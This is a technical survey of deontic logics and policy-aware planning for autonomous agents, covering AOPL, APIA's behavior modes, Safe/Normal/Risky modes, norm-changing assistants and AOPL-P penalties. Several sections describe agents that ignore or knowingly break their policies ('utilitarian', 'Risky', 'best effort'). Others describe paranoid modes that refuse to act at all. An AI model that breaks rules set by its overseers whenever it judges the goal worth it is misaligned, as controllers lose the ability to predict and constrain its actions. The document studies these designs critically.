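Von Wright came to believe that many paradoxes of his logic arose because it did not distinguish sentences from actions, as Pucella and Weissman report in *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies*. One of the first logics to restrict permission to actions was the *dynamic deontic logic* that John-Jules Meyer published in 1988. (He is not the Meyer who designed APIA with Inclezan.) Its central definition is

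    F(a)  =  [a] V

where `[a]` means "after every way of doing *a*" and V marks a violation. An action is permitted if at least one way of doing it avoids a violation, and obligatory if failing to do it always leads to one. If a policy forbids the robot to unlock the door, the robot can still unlock it, but it ends up in a state marked V.

Ron van der Meyden objected that, under this definition, whether an action is permitted depends only on the state it leads to. Suppose someone murders the president and then goes to jail. The murderer being in jail is presumably a good state, so the whole sequence counts as permitted.

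Van der Meyden's own *dynamic logic of permission* (1996) labels each transition between states as permitted or forbidden. A sequence is permitted only if every step in it is, so the murder makes the whole sequence forbidden, whatever follows. AOPL is similar in that compliance also depends on the state and the action together, and a history is compliant only if every event in it is.

Pucella and Weissman extended this logic to let a formula change the policy partway through. `Grant(p, q) r` means that *r* would be true if every single-step transition from a state where *p* holds to a state where *q* holds were permitted. `Revoke(p, q) r` means that *r* would be true if those transitions were forbidden. In one of their examples, Alice has a junior library card and asks for an adult card so that she can read classical philosophy. Before agreeing, the librarian can check which actions, now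 forbidden to Alice, the grant would permit, and may discover that the adult card would also give her access to the section on erotic literature.

A second example is harder to analyse by comparing two policies. A university does not let students pass their thesis defence until they have met their minor requirements. Because every student has to pass the preliminary exam before the defence, the university decides to move this condition to the exam and drop the old rule. Neither policy alone lets a student avoid the requirements, but a student who takes the exam before the change and defends the thesis after it never has to meet them. An AOPL author could find this loophole only by looking at histories that begin under the old rules and end under the new ones.

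The logic can also distinguish two readings of *least privilege*, the principle that people should have only the permissions their job requires. It can mean that removing any single permission would stop them doing the job, or that no set with fewer permissions would be enough. Suppose an employee can reach a file in one step or by a detour of two. A policy that permits only the detour satisfies the first reading, because both steps are needed, but fails the second.

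The drawback of this precision is that a policy, defined here as a set of permitted transitions, forbids anything outside the set and cannot leave an action undecided.

### Acceptable and unacceptable states

AOPL can forbid an action but cannot declare a state of affairs bad. The language nC+, by Marek Sergot and Robert Craven, can do both. Craven calls states and transitions green if they are acceptable and red if they are not, and everything is green unless a law makes it red. A constraint requires every green transition from a green state to end in a green state, so a transition from a green state to a red one is automatically red.

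This closes a loophole in the officer policy. In AOPL, an officer who takes command of a mission and authorizes it afterwards breaks no rule. In nC+ a single law covers both orders of events:

    not-permitted commands(C,M) ∧ authorized(C,M) ∧ ¬colonel(C)

Whichever act comes second leads into a red state and is therefore red. The exception for colonels must be written into the law, because these laws have no ranking like the one AOPL's preferences provide.

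Craven uses the colours to test whether the access rules that software enforces achieve their purpose. In his example, a man and a woman move around four rooms arranged in a square, and the two should not be alone together. If the software grants every request to move, 28 transitions lead to a red state. A first set of rules only reduces the number to 26. A second set keeps the man out of occupied rooms and makes the woman stay where she is if she is alone and the rooms on either side are empty. Five transitions to red states remain, and in all of them the pair are already together and neither moves. Craven removes these by adding two obligations to move apart.

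Those five transitions are all green because the constraint applies only to steps that start in a green state. An engineer who counted red transitions would have stopped at the second attempt, with a system that avoids trouble but cannot recover from it.

### Exceptions and obligations in one logic

Like AOPL, *defeasible deontic logic*, developed by Guido Governatori and colleagues, has strict rules, defeasible rules and a ranking. A defeasible conclusion follows if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable opposing rule is outranked. For example, in 2019 the Italian government issued a decree banning the *Sea-Watch 3*, a charity's vessel, from rescuing migrants in the zone just outside Italy's territorial waters. Suppose another rule obliges ships to assist people in distress nearby. If this duty outranks the decree, the ship must rescue nearby migrants in distress. If nobody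 has ranked the two, neither the obligation nor the ban follows.

AOPL would derive both the duty and the ban in a single answer set, since it does not treat them as opposites. Defeasible deontic logic needs less computation, since once a program has replaced the variables with names, it can compute every conclusion in time proportional to the length of the policy. This makes the logic attractive for supervising agents while they act, and researchers have used it with reinforcement learning. However, an unresolved conflict and a gap can look the same, because both end without a conclusion. Governatori and Antonino Rotolo argued in 2023 that lawyers sometimes need this lack of a conclusion as a premise, since the failure to establish an obligation can support further conclusions.

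Pedro Cabalar and colleagues have instead built deontic operators into ASP, creating Deontic Equilibrium Logic. Merhout and Inclezan describe this logic as an attempt to reconstruct deontic reasoning inside ASP, whereas AOPL is a policy language for applications. An ordinary ASP solver treats `obl` like any other predicate, but Cabalar's approach gives obligation its own meaning, which a translation into ASP preserves. A rule in such a language might make an apology obligatory if an obligatory meeting did not take place and no excuse is known. The last condition uses default negation, which AOPL does not allow in its conditions.

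| Logic | What the verdicts apply to | Action that no rule mentions | Action both required and forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | sentences | permitted or forbidden, but perhaps unknown which | contradiction |
| Meyer's logic | actions, judged by their results | permitted if it can avoid a violation | every option leads to a violation |
| nC+ | states and transitions | acceptable | every option is red |
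| Defeasible deontic logic | whatever the rules describe | no conclusion | neither follows, unless ranked |
| AOPL | an action in a state | no verdict | both statements remain |

### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a case that standard deontic logic cannot represent properly. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum call it the most severe of the logic's paradoxes. It consists of four sentences:

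1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The third sentence is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that takes effect only when somebody has broken another. Laws and contracts are full of them, because fines, apologies and repairs all presuppose that something went wrong. The four sentences are plainly consistent, and none of them follows from the others. With *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them", the natural translation is

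    1. O g
    2. O(g → t)
    3. ¬g → O¬t
    4. ¬g

By the first line, Jones goes in every acceptable world, and by the second, he tells his neighbours in every acceptable world if he goes. He therefore tells them in every acceptable world, which gives O t. The third and fourth lines give O¬t, so Jones is obliged to tell them and obliged not to, which is a contradiction.

Writing the two conditional sentences in the same form removes the contradiction, but one of them then follows from another sentence and adds nothing. If the second becomes `g → O t`, it follows from the fourth, because in classical logic any conditional that begins "if Jones goes" is true when Jones does not go. If the third becomes `O(¬g → ¬t)`, it follows from the first for a similar reason.

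The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version that shows a further problem more clearly. You promise to meet a friend on Friday. If you keep the promise, you should not apologize on Saturday, and if you break it, you should. You break it. If one repairs only the second sentence, about keeping the promise, the duty to keep it and the duty to apologize both hold. Standard deontic logic combines them into a duty to keep the promise and apologize for not keeping it, which philosophers call the *pragmatic oddity*. Repairing the third sentence instead, about breaking the promise, avoids this, but only because the duty to apologize no longer follows from the breach.

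José Carmo and Andrew Jones's 2002 solution distinguishes ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, you ought to keep the promise and not apologize. Once it is settled that you will not keep it, you actually ought to apologize. The two statements use different operators, so they cannot contradict each other. The encyclopedia objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide you, since nobody can satisfy both. It suggests that the obligations are of the same kind but hold at different times.

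AOPL fits this suggestion well, because it gives verdicts one state at a time. The promise becomes

    obl(meet) if friday, promised
    obl(apologize) if saturday, broke_promise
    obl(¬apologize) if saturday, ¬broke_promise

The description of the world makes `broke_promise` true if Friday ends without a meeting. No state contains both the duty to meet and the duty to apologize, so the pragmatic oddity never arises. The rules are also independent of each other. An ASP rule whose condition is false adds nothing to the answer set, but it still applies in states where its condition is true.

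Chisholm's original is less convenient, because Jones has to phone before he goes. A literal translation of the third sentence is `obl(¬tell) if ¬help`. If he phones on Monday and helps on Tuesday, then `¬help` is true on Monday, and the policy obliges him not to phone even though he is going. The author has to replace the future action with something true on Monday, such as a fluent `plans_to_go`:

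    obl(help) if tuesday
    obl(tell) if monday, plans_to_go
    obl(¬tell) if monday, ¬plans_to_go

This removes the contradiction, but under the AOPL rules Jones escapes the duty to phone just by not planning to go. On Monday, while he can still go, it is reasonable to conclude that he ought to phone because he ought to go, and standard deontic logic supports this inference. A policy author who wants to preserve it can make phoning a general duty for Monday and let the third rule override that duty only when it is certain that Jones will stay at home.

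Defeasible deontic logic has a special connective for such cases, written ⊗, which means roughly "or failing that":

    promised ⇒ O meet ⊗ apologize

Under the ⊗ rule, meeting is obligatory, and if you violate that obligation, apologizing becomes obligatory. The rule needs no separate fluent for the breach, which is an advantage when policies change. Suppose the army, or the friend, decides to accept a phone call instead of a meeting. Replacing `meet` with `call` in the ⊗ rule also changes what counts as the breach. In AOPL, someone also has to change the law that makes `broke_promise` true, or people who phoned as agreed will still owe an apology.

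Some contrary-to-duty rules involve no sequence in time. A holiday village might require that there be no fence around a cottage, and that any fence there is be white. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum distinguish what ought to be from what someone ought to do, and these two rules concern what ought to be. AOPL can express only what someone ought to do, so it can forbid building a fence and oblige the owner to paint any non-white fence white. In nC+ the first rule makes every state with a fence red, meaning not permitted. The second rule then changes nothing, because states with white fences and states with brown fences are both already red.

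### Weak and strong permission

In standard deontic logic, permission is only the absence of a prohibition. Philosophers call this *weak permission* and contrast it with *strong permission*, which exists when a rule explicitly permits the action. AOPL's two grades of compliance match this distinction. A colonel has strong permission to take command, while a captain who did not authorize the mission has only weak permission.

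The difference matters when someone adds a prohibition. Suppose the army introduces a defeasible rule that officers in their first year of service may not command missions. A new captain who did not authorize the mission may no longer command it, because the rule fills a gap in the policy. For a new colonel, the rule conflicts with the colonel rule, and the policy stays ambiguous until its author ranks the two. Policy authors therefore have a reason to grant a strong permission even when no rule forbids the action, since it protects its holder from later rules and a gap does not.

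An AOPL rule can refer to strong permission but not to weak permission. The condition `permitted(e)` holds if the policy explicitly permits *e*, but expressing "nothing forbids *e*" would need default negation. The definition of permission as "not obligatory not to" is ambiguous in the same way. Written in AOPL as `¬obl(¬e)`, it means that a rule has released the agent from a duty to refrain from *e*, which is much stronger than the absence of such a duty.

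Other researchers have tried to derive implicit permissions from explicit ones. In *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (2025), explicit permissions determine which states are preferable to others, and this ordering determines what is implicitly permitted under a given condition.

### Tea or coffee

A host who tells a guest "you may take tea or coffee" lets the guest choose either. In standard deontic logic, the permission means only that tea or coffee occurs in some acceptable world. That is true if tea is permitted and coffee is forbidden. The obvious remedy is a new axiom, under which permission for "tea or coffee" implies permission for each. It has a disastrous result:

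1. Tea is permitted.
2. So "tea or stealing the silver" is permitted, because it is true in any world where the guest takes tea.
3. By the new axiom, stealing the silver is permitted.

Van der Meyden avoids this with two permission operators. In Pucella and Weissman's example, Alice can get a file by downloading it or by copying it from a disk, and the policy allows only copying. `Perm(download ∪ copy)` is true because at least one way is permitted. `FreePerm(download ∪ copy)` is false because free permission requires every way to be permitted. The host is giving free permission, so step 2 fails, because adding theft to the options adds a way that is not permitted.

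The stronger operator is also peculiar, because it makes every impossible action freely permitted. If the house has no coffee, there is no way to make coffee, so every way of making it is permitted. Pucella and Weissman think many computer applications can do without the distinction, and none of their own examples of policy change depends on it.

In AOPL the problem cannot arise, because a permission names one elementary action. The host's offer becomes two rules, `permitted(tea)` and `permitted(coffee)`, and the guest may choose. But the guest may also take both at once, since each part of the compound action is permitted. To exclude this, the author can make the two permissions defeasible and add strict prohibitions that mention actions:

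    ¬permitted(tea) if coffee
    ¬permitted(coffee) if tea

A guest who takes tea now and coffee five minutes later still complies. Preventing that would require a fluent for having had a drink.

### What the open links gain and cost

Leaving `permitted` and `obl` unconnected makes it easier to combine policies. Suppose a hospital has one policy for patient records and another for drugs. If each forbids whatever it does not permit, the first forbids every action with drugs and the second forbids opening any record, so together they forbid nearly everything. Pucella and Weissman observe that logics of permission typically assume that whatever is not permitted is forbidden. They say that policies for the same system can be merged sensibly if an action may be neither permitted nor forbidden. They leave this possibility to future work on their own logic, but AOPL already allows it.

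Because these links are missing, software can also report a clash instead of failing on it, and each author can choose which links to add. A company might decide that every obligation also grants permission, while an army might not want its orders to do so.

The most specific complaints come from researchers who use the language. Tummala and Inclezan say the missing link causes policies that both require and forbid an action, and Inclezan sees a gap in how the original work handles the way the two kinds of rule interact. Whoever writes a policy has to know which links ordinary readers take for granted, because the language includes no reminder to state them.

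AOPL also lacks general laws like those Pucella and Weissman prove for their logic. Their axioms are complete, so every formula true in all models has a proof. In one of their examples, Alice writes a policy, Bob writes another that is easier to implement, and Bob needs to show that both permit exactly the same actions. Bob can write this claim as a statement in their logic and check it, but in AOPL he has to compare the answer sets of two programs in every state, using a method outside the language.

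Finally, an AOPL obligation names a single action or its omission, so "pay by cash or by card" has no direct translation. In standard deontic logic it is simply `O(cash ∨ card)`. An AOPL author can approximate it with conditions that mention actions:

    obl(card) if ¬cash
    obl(cash) if ¬card

A customer who pays either way complies, but one who does not pay at all violates two obligations, even though the English rule contains only one. Any system that counts violations will therefore count two, and any system that fines each violation will fine the customer twice.

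## Planning under a policy

An agent that plans under a policy has to apply AOPL's compliance tests to actions it is only considering, whereas an auditor applies them to actions the agent has already taken. The auditor can stop at "weakly compliant", but an agent with three weakly compliant plans still has to pick one. If every plan breaks a rule, the agent has to break a rule or give up its goal.

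Meyer and Inclezan designed their agent architecture, APIA, to make this step. They point out that Gelfond and Lobo's tests are written from the position of an outside observer who looks back over every agent's actions, whereas a planning agent controls only its own. An APIA policy therefore covers only the agent's own actions, and only future actions count towards compliance.

### APIA's loop

APIA extends an earlier architecture by Justin Blount, Gelfond and Marcello Balduccini for agents with *intentions*, which means that the agent keeps working on a plan from one step to the next instead of starting afresh each time. The agent repeats this loop:

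1. Interpret the latest observations. If something has changed unexpectedly, assume that an unseen event caused it.
2. Find the next action, either from the plan in progress or from a new one.
3. Attempt the action, which may fail, and record the attempt.
4. Observe the world and record what has changed.
5. Return to step 1.

The designer can store ready-made plans in the agent's memory, each labelled with the goal it achieves. The agent computes other plans when it needs them.

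APIA builds the policy into the goals that a human controller gives the agent and leaves the loop unchanged. For every fluent *f* about the physical world, it adds a fluent `policy_compliant(f)`, which is true if *f* is true and the agent has kept to a minimum level of compliance along the way. For example, the controller selects the compliant version of "Bob has been greeted" instead of the original goal. Because the loop already abandons plans that can no longer reach their goal, it now also abandons plans that have become non-compliant.

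The level of compliance comes from the two fluents that track the agent's history, which these laws govern for every physical action *a*:

    a causes ¬auth_compliance(strong) if not permitted(a)
    a causes ¬auth_compliance(weak) if ¬permitted(a)

If a step violates the policy and makes either fluent false, that fluent stays false for the rest of the plan. Two more fluents track compliance with obligations to act and obligations to refrain in the same way.

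An agent that must always be strongly compliant cannot reach a goal if the only route includes an action that the policy does not mention. APIA therefore adds *ignore actions*, which the agent performs at the same time as a physical action. `ignore_not_permitted(a)` cancels the effect of *a* on strong compliance for that step, and `ignore_neg_permitted(a)` cancels its effect on weak compliance. Similar actions waive obligations. Ignore actions change nothing in the physical world. The controller sets the agent's *behavior mode* by deciding which ignore actions the agent may use and how sparingly.

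### From paranoid to utilitarian

APIA has six modes for authorizations:

| Mode | Takes underspecified actions | Takes forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | never | never |
| Cautious | if no better plan exists | never |
| Subordinate | freely | never |
| Best effort | if no better plan exists | if no better plan exists |
| Subordinate when possible | freely | if no better plan exists |
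| Utilitarian | freely | freely |

Meyer and Inclezan rule out the three other combinations because these would treat a gap in the policy more strictly than a prohibition. The "utilitarian" agent disregards the policy and behaves exactly like an agent of the earlier architecture. Its name is misleading, because it does not weigh consequences.

The solver minimizes the number of ignore actions to check whether a better plan exists. This also lets it compare plans within the same class. For example, it ranks a weakly compliant plan with one underspecified step above one with four, whereas Gelfond and Lobo's definitions do not distinguish between them. However, the solver has to rank the two kinds of ignore action. A forbidden action needs both kinds because it is prohibited and also lacks a permission. If the solver simply added up ignore actions, it would choose one forbidden step, which needs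 two, over three underspecified steps, which need three.

The controller sets the mode for obligations separately. A subordinate agent meets all of them, a best-effort agent meets them when it can, and a utilitarian agent ignores them. Two further modes treat omissions and acts differently. In the "permit omissions" mode, an agent can skip a required action when it has no better plan, but it never does anything it is obliged not to do. The "permit commissions" mode reverses this. A hospital might choose "permit omissions" for a delivery robot, so that it can bring blood to a patient even if it misses a scheduled report, but can never enter an operating theatre it must stay out of.

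### Alice and her busy supervisor

Alice is in Room 1 of a row of four rooms and wants to greet Bob in Room 4. As before, she normally has permission to greet him if he is not busy, or if he is busy and she has knocked. Now Bob is also her supervisor, and a strict rule forbids greeting a supervisor who is busy. Bob is free when Alice sets out, so her stored plan to walk through three doors and greet him is strongly compliant. She starts it in every mode. When she reaches Room 3, she sees that Bob is busy and infers that he began working a moment earlier. Greeting him, the last step of her plan, is now forbidden.

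A paranoid Alice abandons the plan and looks for another. Knocking doesn't help, because the strict rule overrides the permission it would give her. She finds no compliant plan, so she treats the goal as futile and waits until something changes. A best-effort Alice also finds no compliant plan, but she then greets Bob anyway, using both ignore actions. A utilitarian Alice continues with the original plan.

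The best-effort and utilitarian versions of Alice both interrupt Bob, her supervisor, in the same way. If Bob were only a colleague, the best-effort Alice would knock first and the utilitarian Alice would walk straight in. The best-effort Alice does not wait for Bob to finish working because she cannot make him stop and her model of the world does not predict when he will, so waiting is not a plan that reaches her goal. The condition "if no better plan exists" covers only the plans that the agent can find at that moment, so an agent described as making its best effort can be less patient than most people would expect.

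The agent's initial knowledge also matters. In another version of the example, a rule normally forbids entering private offices. Room 4 is a private office, and because this is a fixed fact, the paranoid Alice gives up before leaving Room 1. According to Inclezan and colleagues, Meyer and Inclezan also proposed scheduling less compliant actions late in a plan, because someone else may achieve the goal before the agent has to perform them.

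### Required but not permitted

A policy can require an action that no rule permits, such as when a superior orders a captain to command a mission that someone else authorized. A paranoid agent, which takes only explicitly permitted actions, then has no compliant choice if it must also meet its obligations.

The problem affects everything else the agent does. Whatever its goal, the agent must either take command or not in the first step of its plan, and each option makes one of the compliance fluents false. It therefore has no compliant way even to file a report or leave the room. Under APIA, past actions do not count against the agent, but this does not help while the order stands, because the same obligation applies again at every step.

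Inclezan gives this clash low urgency, which makes sense for a cautious agent, since it would take command with a single ignore action. For a paranoid agent, the clash is as bad as an order to do something forbidden, so anyone who uses that mode should first add a rule that permits whatever the policy requires.

### Safe, Normal and Risky

Charles Harders and Inclezan took a simpler approach in 2023. Their three modes score each plan on a few measures and put the measures in order of importance. Tummala and Inclezan summarize the modes as follows:

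| Mode | Non-compliant actions | Most important measure | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | excluded | highest percentage of strongly compliant actions | shortest plan |
| Normal | excluded | shortest plan | highest percentage of strongly compliant actions |
| Risky | allowed | shortest plan | none |

Risky does not seek out violations. It includes a forbidden action only if the action appears in one of the shortest plans. In the language of the solver clingo, Safe takes four lines:

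    #maximize {N@2 : p_sa(N)}.
    #minimize {N@1 : l(N)}.
    :- n_na(N), N != 0.
    :- n_no(N), N != 0.

`p_sa` is the percentage of actions that the policy explicitly permits, and `l` is the length of the plan. The numbers after the @ signs set the order of importance, so the solver compares lengths only when two plans have the same percentage. The last two lines eliminate any plan that violates an authorization or an obligation. Swapping the 2 and the 1 turns Safe into Normal.

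Scoring a plan by its percentage of permitted steps can favor padded plans. Suppose a two-step plan has one permitted step and one underspecified step, for a score of 50%. Adding two pointless but permitted steps raises the score to 75%, so a Safe agent prefers the longer plan even though it still includes the underspecified step. Inclezan and colleagues observed something similar in an agent that had to cross a building. In their "cautious" mode, which is close to Safe, the agent planned ten steps where four were enough, because it took extra steps to unlock a door that it had explicit permission to unlock. They keep the mode because some people may behave this way too. A controller who wants to avoid padding can instead minimize the number of underspecified actions, as APIA in effect does.

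That "cautious" mode comes from a small language in which controllers can define their own modes by combining such measures. The language has five ready-made modes: paranoid, cautious, pragmatic, lazy and non-conforming. Pragmatic is close to Normal, and non-conforming is the same as Risky. A lazy agent has to meet its obligations but may do forbidden things, as long as it keeps their percentage low. The agent can lower this percentage, too, by adding harmless steps.

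Inclezan and colleagues tested the five modes on eleven traffic scenarios for a self-driving car. The paranoid mode found no plan in any of them. Traffic rules mostly state what drivers may not do, so hardly any plan consists entirely of explicitly permitted actions. The researchers expect this mode to be useful only in places with very high security. In every scenario, the cautious, pragmatic and lazy plans were equally long, and the non-conforming plan was shorter in nine of the eleven. Some cautious and pragmatic plans had the car drive at 5 miles per hour on a street with a limit of 25, because the modes count steps regardless of how long each one lasts.

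The modes also differ when the policy both requires and forbids an action, as when a captain who authorized a mission is ordered to command it. Obeying and refusing both violate the policy. The cautious and pragmatic modes exclude every violation, so neither has a plan here, although Inclezan and colleagues describe them as accepting actions that are both required and forbidden while limiting their number. The lazy mode puts obligations above prohibitions, so a lazy captain obeys.

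Risky has the opposite weakness. It ranks plans only by length, so a route through a group of crossing pedestrians ranks the same as any other route with the same number of steps. Tummala and Inclezan later used penalties to distinguish such plans.

### Changing the mode during a task

Meyer and Inclezan suggested letting a controller change an agent's mode while it works. Glaze and Inclezan later built a simulator that does this for the mining robot that has to collect gold, silver and iron in that order. The mine is a grid of nine squares with low, medium or high risk, and the robot starts in the centre. In Safe mode the robot must stay out of medium-risk and high-risk squares, and in Normal mode only out of high-risk squares. In Risky mode it ignores the risk and the order of the ores.

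In their main example, the plans are as follows:

| Mode | Steps | Order of collection |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 14 | gold, silver, iron |
| Normal | 12 | gold, silver, iron |
| Risky | 7 | silver, iron, gold |
| Safe, then Normal, then Risky | 10 | gold, silver, iron |

In the last row, the robot collects the gold in Safe mode, and the controller switches it to Normal at step 3. The robot then takes a shorter route to the silver through a medium-risk square. At step 7 the controller switches it to Risky, and the robot goes straight through the centre to the iron, which saves two steps compared with staying in Normal. The robot still collects the ores in the right order, because only the iron was left by the time it could ignore the order.

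The difference between 14 and 12 steps comes entirely from the extra rules about risk. The policy for the mine contains only obligations, so every action is underspecified and Safe's preference for explicit permission has no effect. The example therefore tests what happens when a controller changes the rules during a task, and gives little evidence about the ranking of measures that originally defined the modes.

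When the mode changes, the program passes the history so far to the solver as fixed facts, and the solver computes a new plan from that step on. The program checks each past action against the mode in force when it was taken, so a robot that has crossed a high-risk square in Risky mode can still return to Safe. This keeps more information than APIA's approach, which disregards past violations, because an action that broke the rules in force at the time still counts as a violation.

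The robot does not know that its mode may change, so if Safe mode did not allow it to collect all three ores, it would have no plan for the full goal and would do nothing. Glaze and Inclezan therefore treat each ore as a *subgoal* and have the robot achieve as many as it can. In one scenario, only the gold lies in a safe area, so the robot in Safe mode collects it and then waits until the controller allows more risk. This works well for ores because each is useful on its own, but it would work badly for a task that is dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a patient from bed to a wheelchair.

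Each switch between modes requires another run of the solver. In 14 scenarios about crossing a building, planning took about 7 to 10 seconds in a single mode and 13 to 16 seconds with one switch. That is fast enough for a simulation or a slow-moving robot but too slow for a car in an emergency.

### Agents that decide for themselves

In all of these systems, a person decides how much the policy matters. Another line of research leaves more of that decision to the agent. It starts from the *belief-desire-intention* model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires it might pursue, and intentions it has committed to. APIA's agents also follow this model, but their controller chooses the mode.

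*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues) describes an agent that chooses plans from a library and checks them against rules that switch on and off. In its example, software assistants help a team respond to a flood. One rule forbids evacuating people into an area while it is unsafe. Another applies after a high-risk area has been evacuated, and requires the team to send emergency services there from one of the next three areas until the high-risk area is secure.

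Suppose there are five areas, numbered in order, and only area 1 is high-risk. The plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to another area, and send emergency services from an area with a higher number than the one that received the people. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the people cannot go there. The services have to come from area 2, 3 or 4. The only compliant choice is therefore to evacuate to area 3 and send the services from area 4. This agent excludes only the choices that break a rule, whereas earlier systems might have discarded the whole plan because one version of it broke a rule.

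If no version of the plan complies, the agent can break a few selected rules at a time when its goal is valuable enough. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several related designs, including agents that weigh the benefit of a violation against the expected sanction. Meneguzzi and colleagues leave permissions out of their rules for simplicity, so their agent cannot distinguish an explicitly permitted action from one that no rule mentions, which makes a paranoid mode impossible to define for it.

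*PAVE* (2026) gives the judgment to a language model that plays simulated people. For a rule such as stopping at a red light, the model estimates, on a scale from 1 to 100, how strongly a character believes that others expect obedience and how much the character would gain by breaking the rule. The estimated gain is higher for an impatient character. The model also judges whether the situation justifies a violation. This may be a realistic way to simulate pedestrians, but a rescue service would probably not want its robot's compliance with the rules to depend on a description of the robot's temperament.

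Leaving the decision to the agent is useful when the controller is out of contact or too slow. The agent's choices then depend on the values it assigns to its goals, and a mistake in those values can lead it to break rules its designers expected it to keep. If the agent follows a mode instead, the controller knows in advance which kinds of violation the agent will consider.

### Seeing a violation coming

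An agent can intend to follow every rule and still make a plan that breaks one. *The Goal after Tomorrow* (Pardo and Straßer, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants to meet a friend at a party. People at a party ought to bring snacks, but the shops will be closed by the time this person arrives. A standard belief-desire-intention agent starts with only the goal of meeting the friend, so it may plan to go straight to the party. The obligation to have snacks applies only once the agent arrives, when it can no longer buy any.

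Agents that revise their plans after every action have the same problem, because they revise too late. Pardo and Straßer solve this by having the agent simulate the plan before carrying it out. When the simulated agent arrives at the party, the new obligation appears, and the planner finds no way to meet it from there. The agent can then reject this plan and look for one that visits the shop first.

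The planners based on AOPL already have some of this foresight, since they check every step of a candidate plan against the policy. But they can miss a violation that comes after the last step they consider. Simulation also reveals only what the agent can predict, so it would not have shown Alice that Bob was about to start work.

### When the rules change

Sometimes the rules change while the agent is working. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, consider an assistant that looks after private information for a woman named Karli. She first tells it not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. When she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them. She never withdraws an earlier statement or ranks one above another, so the assistant has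 to work out what she wants now.

In sensitive matters, the assistant assumes that whatever Karli has not permitted is forbidden. When a permission and a prohibition conflict, the assistant follows the permission only if it is more recent and the prohibition covers everything the permission covers. The permission about prescriptions overrides the ban on sharing records because it is newer and falls entirely within the ban. If Karli later repeats the general ban, the repeated ban cancels the permission.

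A broad permission never cancels a narrower ban. If Karli says "do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" and later says "you may share my medical records", the agent still may not tell her husband about the prescriptions unless she specifically lifts that ban. An AOPL author would have to write a preference to settle each such conflict, but this method settles them automatically, based on the order and breadth of the statements. It favors secrecy, which is sensible for medical records but might frustrate Karli if she meant her later statement to replace all her earlier ones.

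Olson and colleagues use the resulting verdicts as preconditions of plans. The assistant therefore carries out only plans it can show to be permissible, but this also weakens obligations. For example, the rule "You must share my health conditions with my children" only allows the assistant to share them if someone asks. In AOPL, an agent that stayed silent would violate the obligation.

They tested the method in a chat program called SocialBot, which correctly answered all 1,536 questions in a set of artificial dialogues. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, and then permits sharing his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer. The permission is newer, but it covers everyone while the ban covers only Socrates, so the ban takes precedence. The dialogues include every kind of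 conflict that Olson and colleagues define, but they use simple sentences and involve only one kind of action, sharing preferences. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the program applies its rules correctly, but much weaker evidence that it would understand a real family. SocialBot also cannot weigh the wishes of several people, for example if Karli's husband objected to what she wanted to share.

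### Does a mode that ignores the policy belong?

Utilitarian, Risky and non-conforming agents all ignore the policy when they plan. It is fair to ask why anyone who has written a policy and translated it into ASP would include a setting in which agents ignore it.

Inclezan and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to save someone's life, where complying with the policy might make the rescue too slow. But a rescue justifies breaking a rule only when breaking it helps the rescue. An agent in Risky mode will break a rule to save a single step, and if a compliant plan and a non-compliant plan are equally short, it does not prefer the compliant one. APIA's best-effort mode works better when a rescue is impossible without a violation. However, if a compliant rescue is possible but too slow, best effort would still choose it. The controller could rule out slow plans by setting a deadline,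 and best effort would then break only the rules it must break to meet that deadline.

Their other reason is that policymakers can use such agents to simulate people. Glaze and Inclezan also expect their software to be useful for this. Some drivers ignore speed limits, and a city that tests a new traffic rule only on obedient drivers will not learn what happens when others break it. This argument is much stronger because the simulated agent can do no harm and its disobedience is what the policymaker wants to study. The mode is also a useful baseline for measuring how much compliance lengthens a plan. In the mine, following the rules in Normal mode adds five steps.

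Best-effort mode leaves a record, which is another advantage for an agent that acts in the real world. If Alice greets her busy supervisor in this mode, she performs two ignore actions, and anyone who reads her plan can see which action she excused and why it needed excusing. In utilitarian mode, APIA skips the ignore actions to save computation, so her plan contains only the greeting.

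## Penalties for breaking rules, and explanations of agents' choices

An agent in Risky mode compares plans only by their length. To choose well between plans that break rules, it also needs a measure of how serious each violation is. In December 2025, Tummala and Inclezan published AOPL-P, an extension of AOPL that lets a policy's author attach penalty points to rules. Tummala had sketched the idea in 2023 in *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, with a scale from 1 to 3.

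### How AOPL-P charges penalties

AOPL-P adds one form of statement to AOPL:

    penalty(r, p) if cond

Here *r* is the label of a prohibition or an obligation, *p* is the number of points for violating it, and *cond* is a set of fixed facts, which may be empty. In the traffic example, rule r6 obliges a self-driving car to stop at a location L while pedestrians are crossing there. The statement `penalty(r6(L), 3)` sets the penalty for each violation at 3 points.

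One rule can have several penalties. Rule r1 normally forbids the car to exceed the speed limit by more than 5 mph on roads where the limit is below 55. If the car drives from L1 to L2 at speed S and the limit is S1, the penalties are

    penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1), 1) if S - S1 < 10
    penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1), 2) if S - S1 >= 10, S - S1 < 20
    penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1), 3) if S - S1 >= 20

The program charges a penalty at any step where a rule applies and the agent does one of the following:

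- performs an action that the rule forbids
- fails to perform an action that the rule requires
- performs an action that the rule obliges it not to perform

Like Inclezan's tests for faults, AOPL-P treats policy rules as data. To find forbidden actions, the program looks for a rule that applies at some step and forbids an action in that step of the plan, then looks up the rule's penalty. It records the charge as `add_penalty(R,P,I)`, where R is the policy rule, P the number of points and I the time step. If an exception overrides the rule at that step, the agent pays nothing. A single line adds up the penalties for the whole plan:

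    cumulative_penalty(N) :- #sum{P,R,I : add_penalty(R,P,I)} = N.

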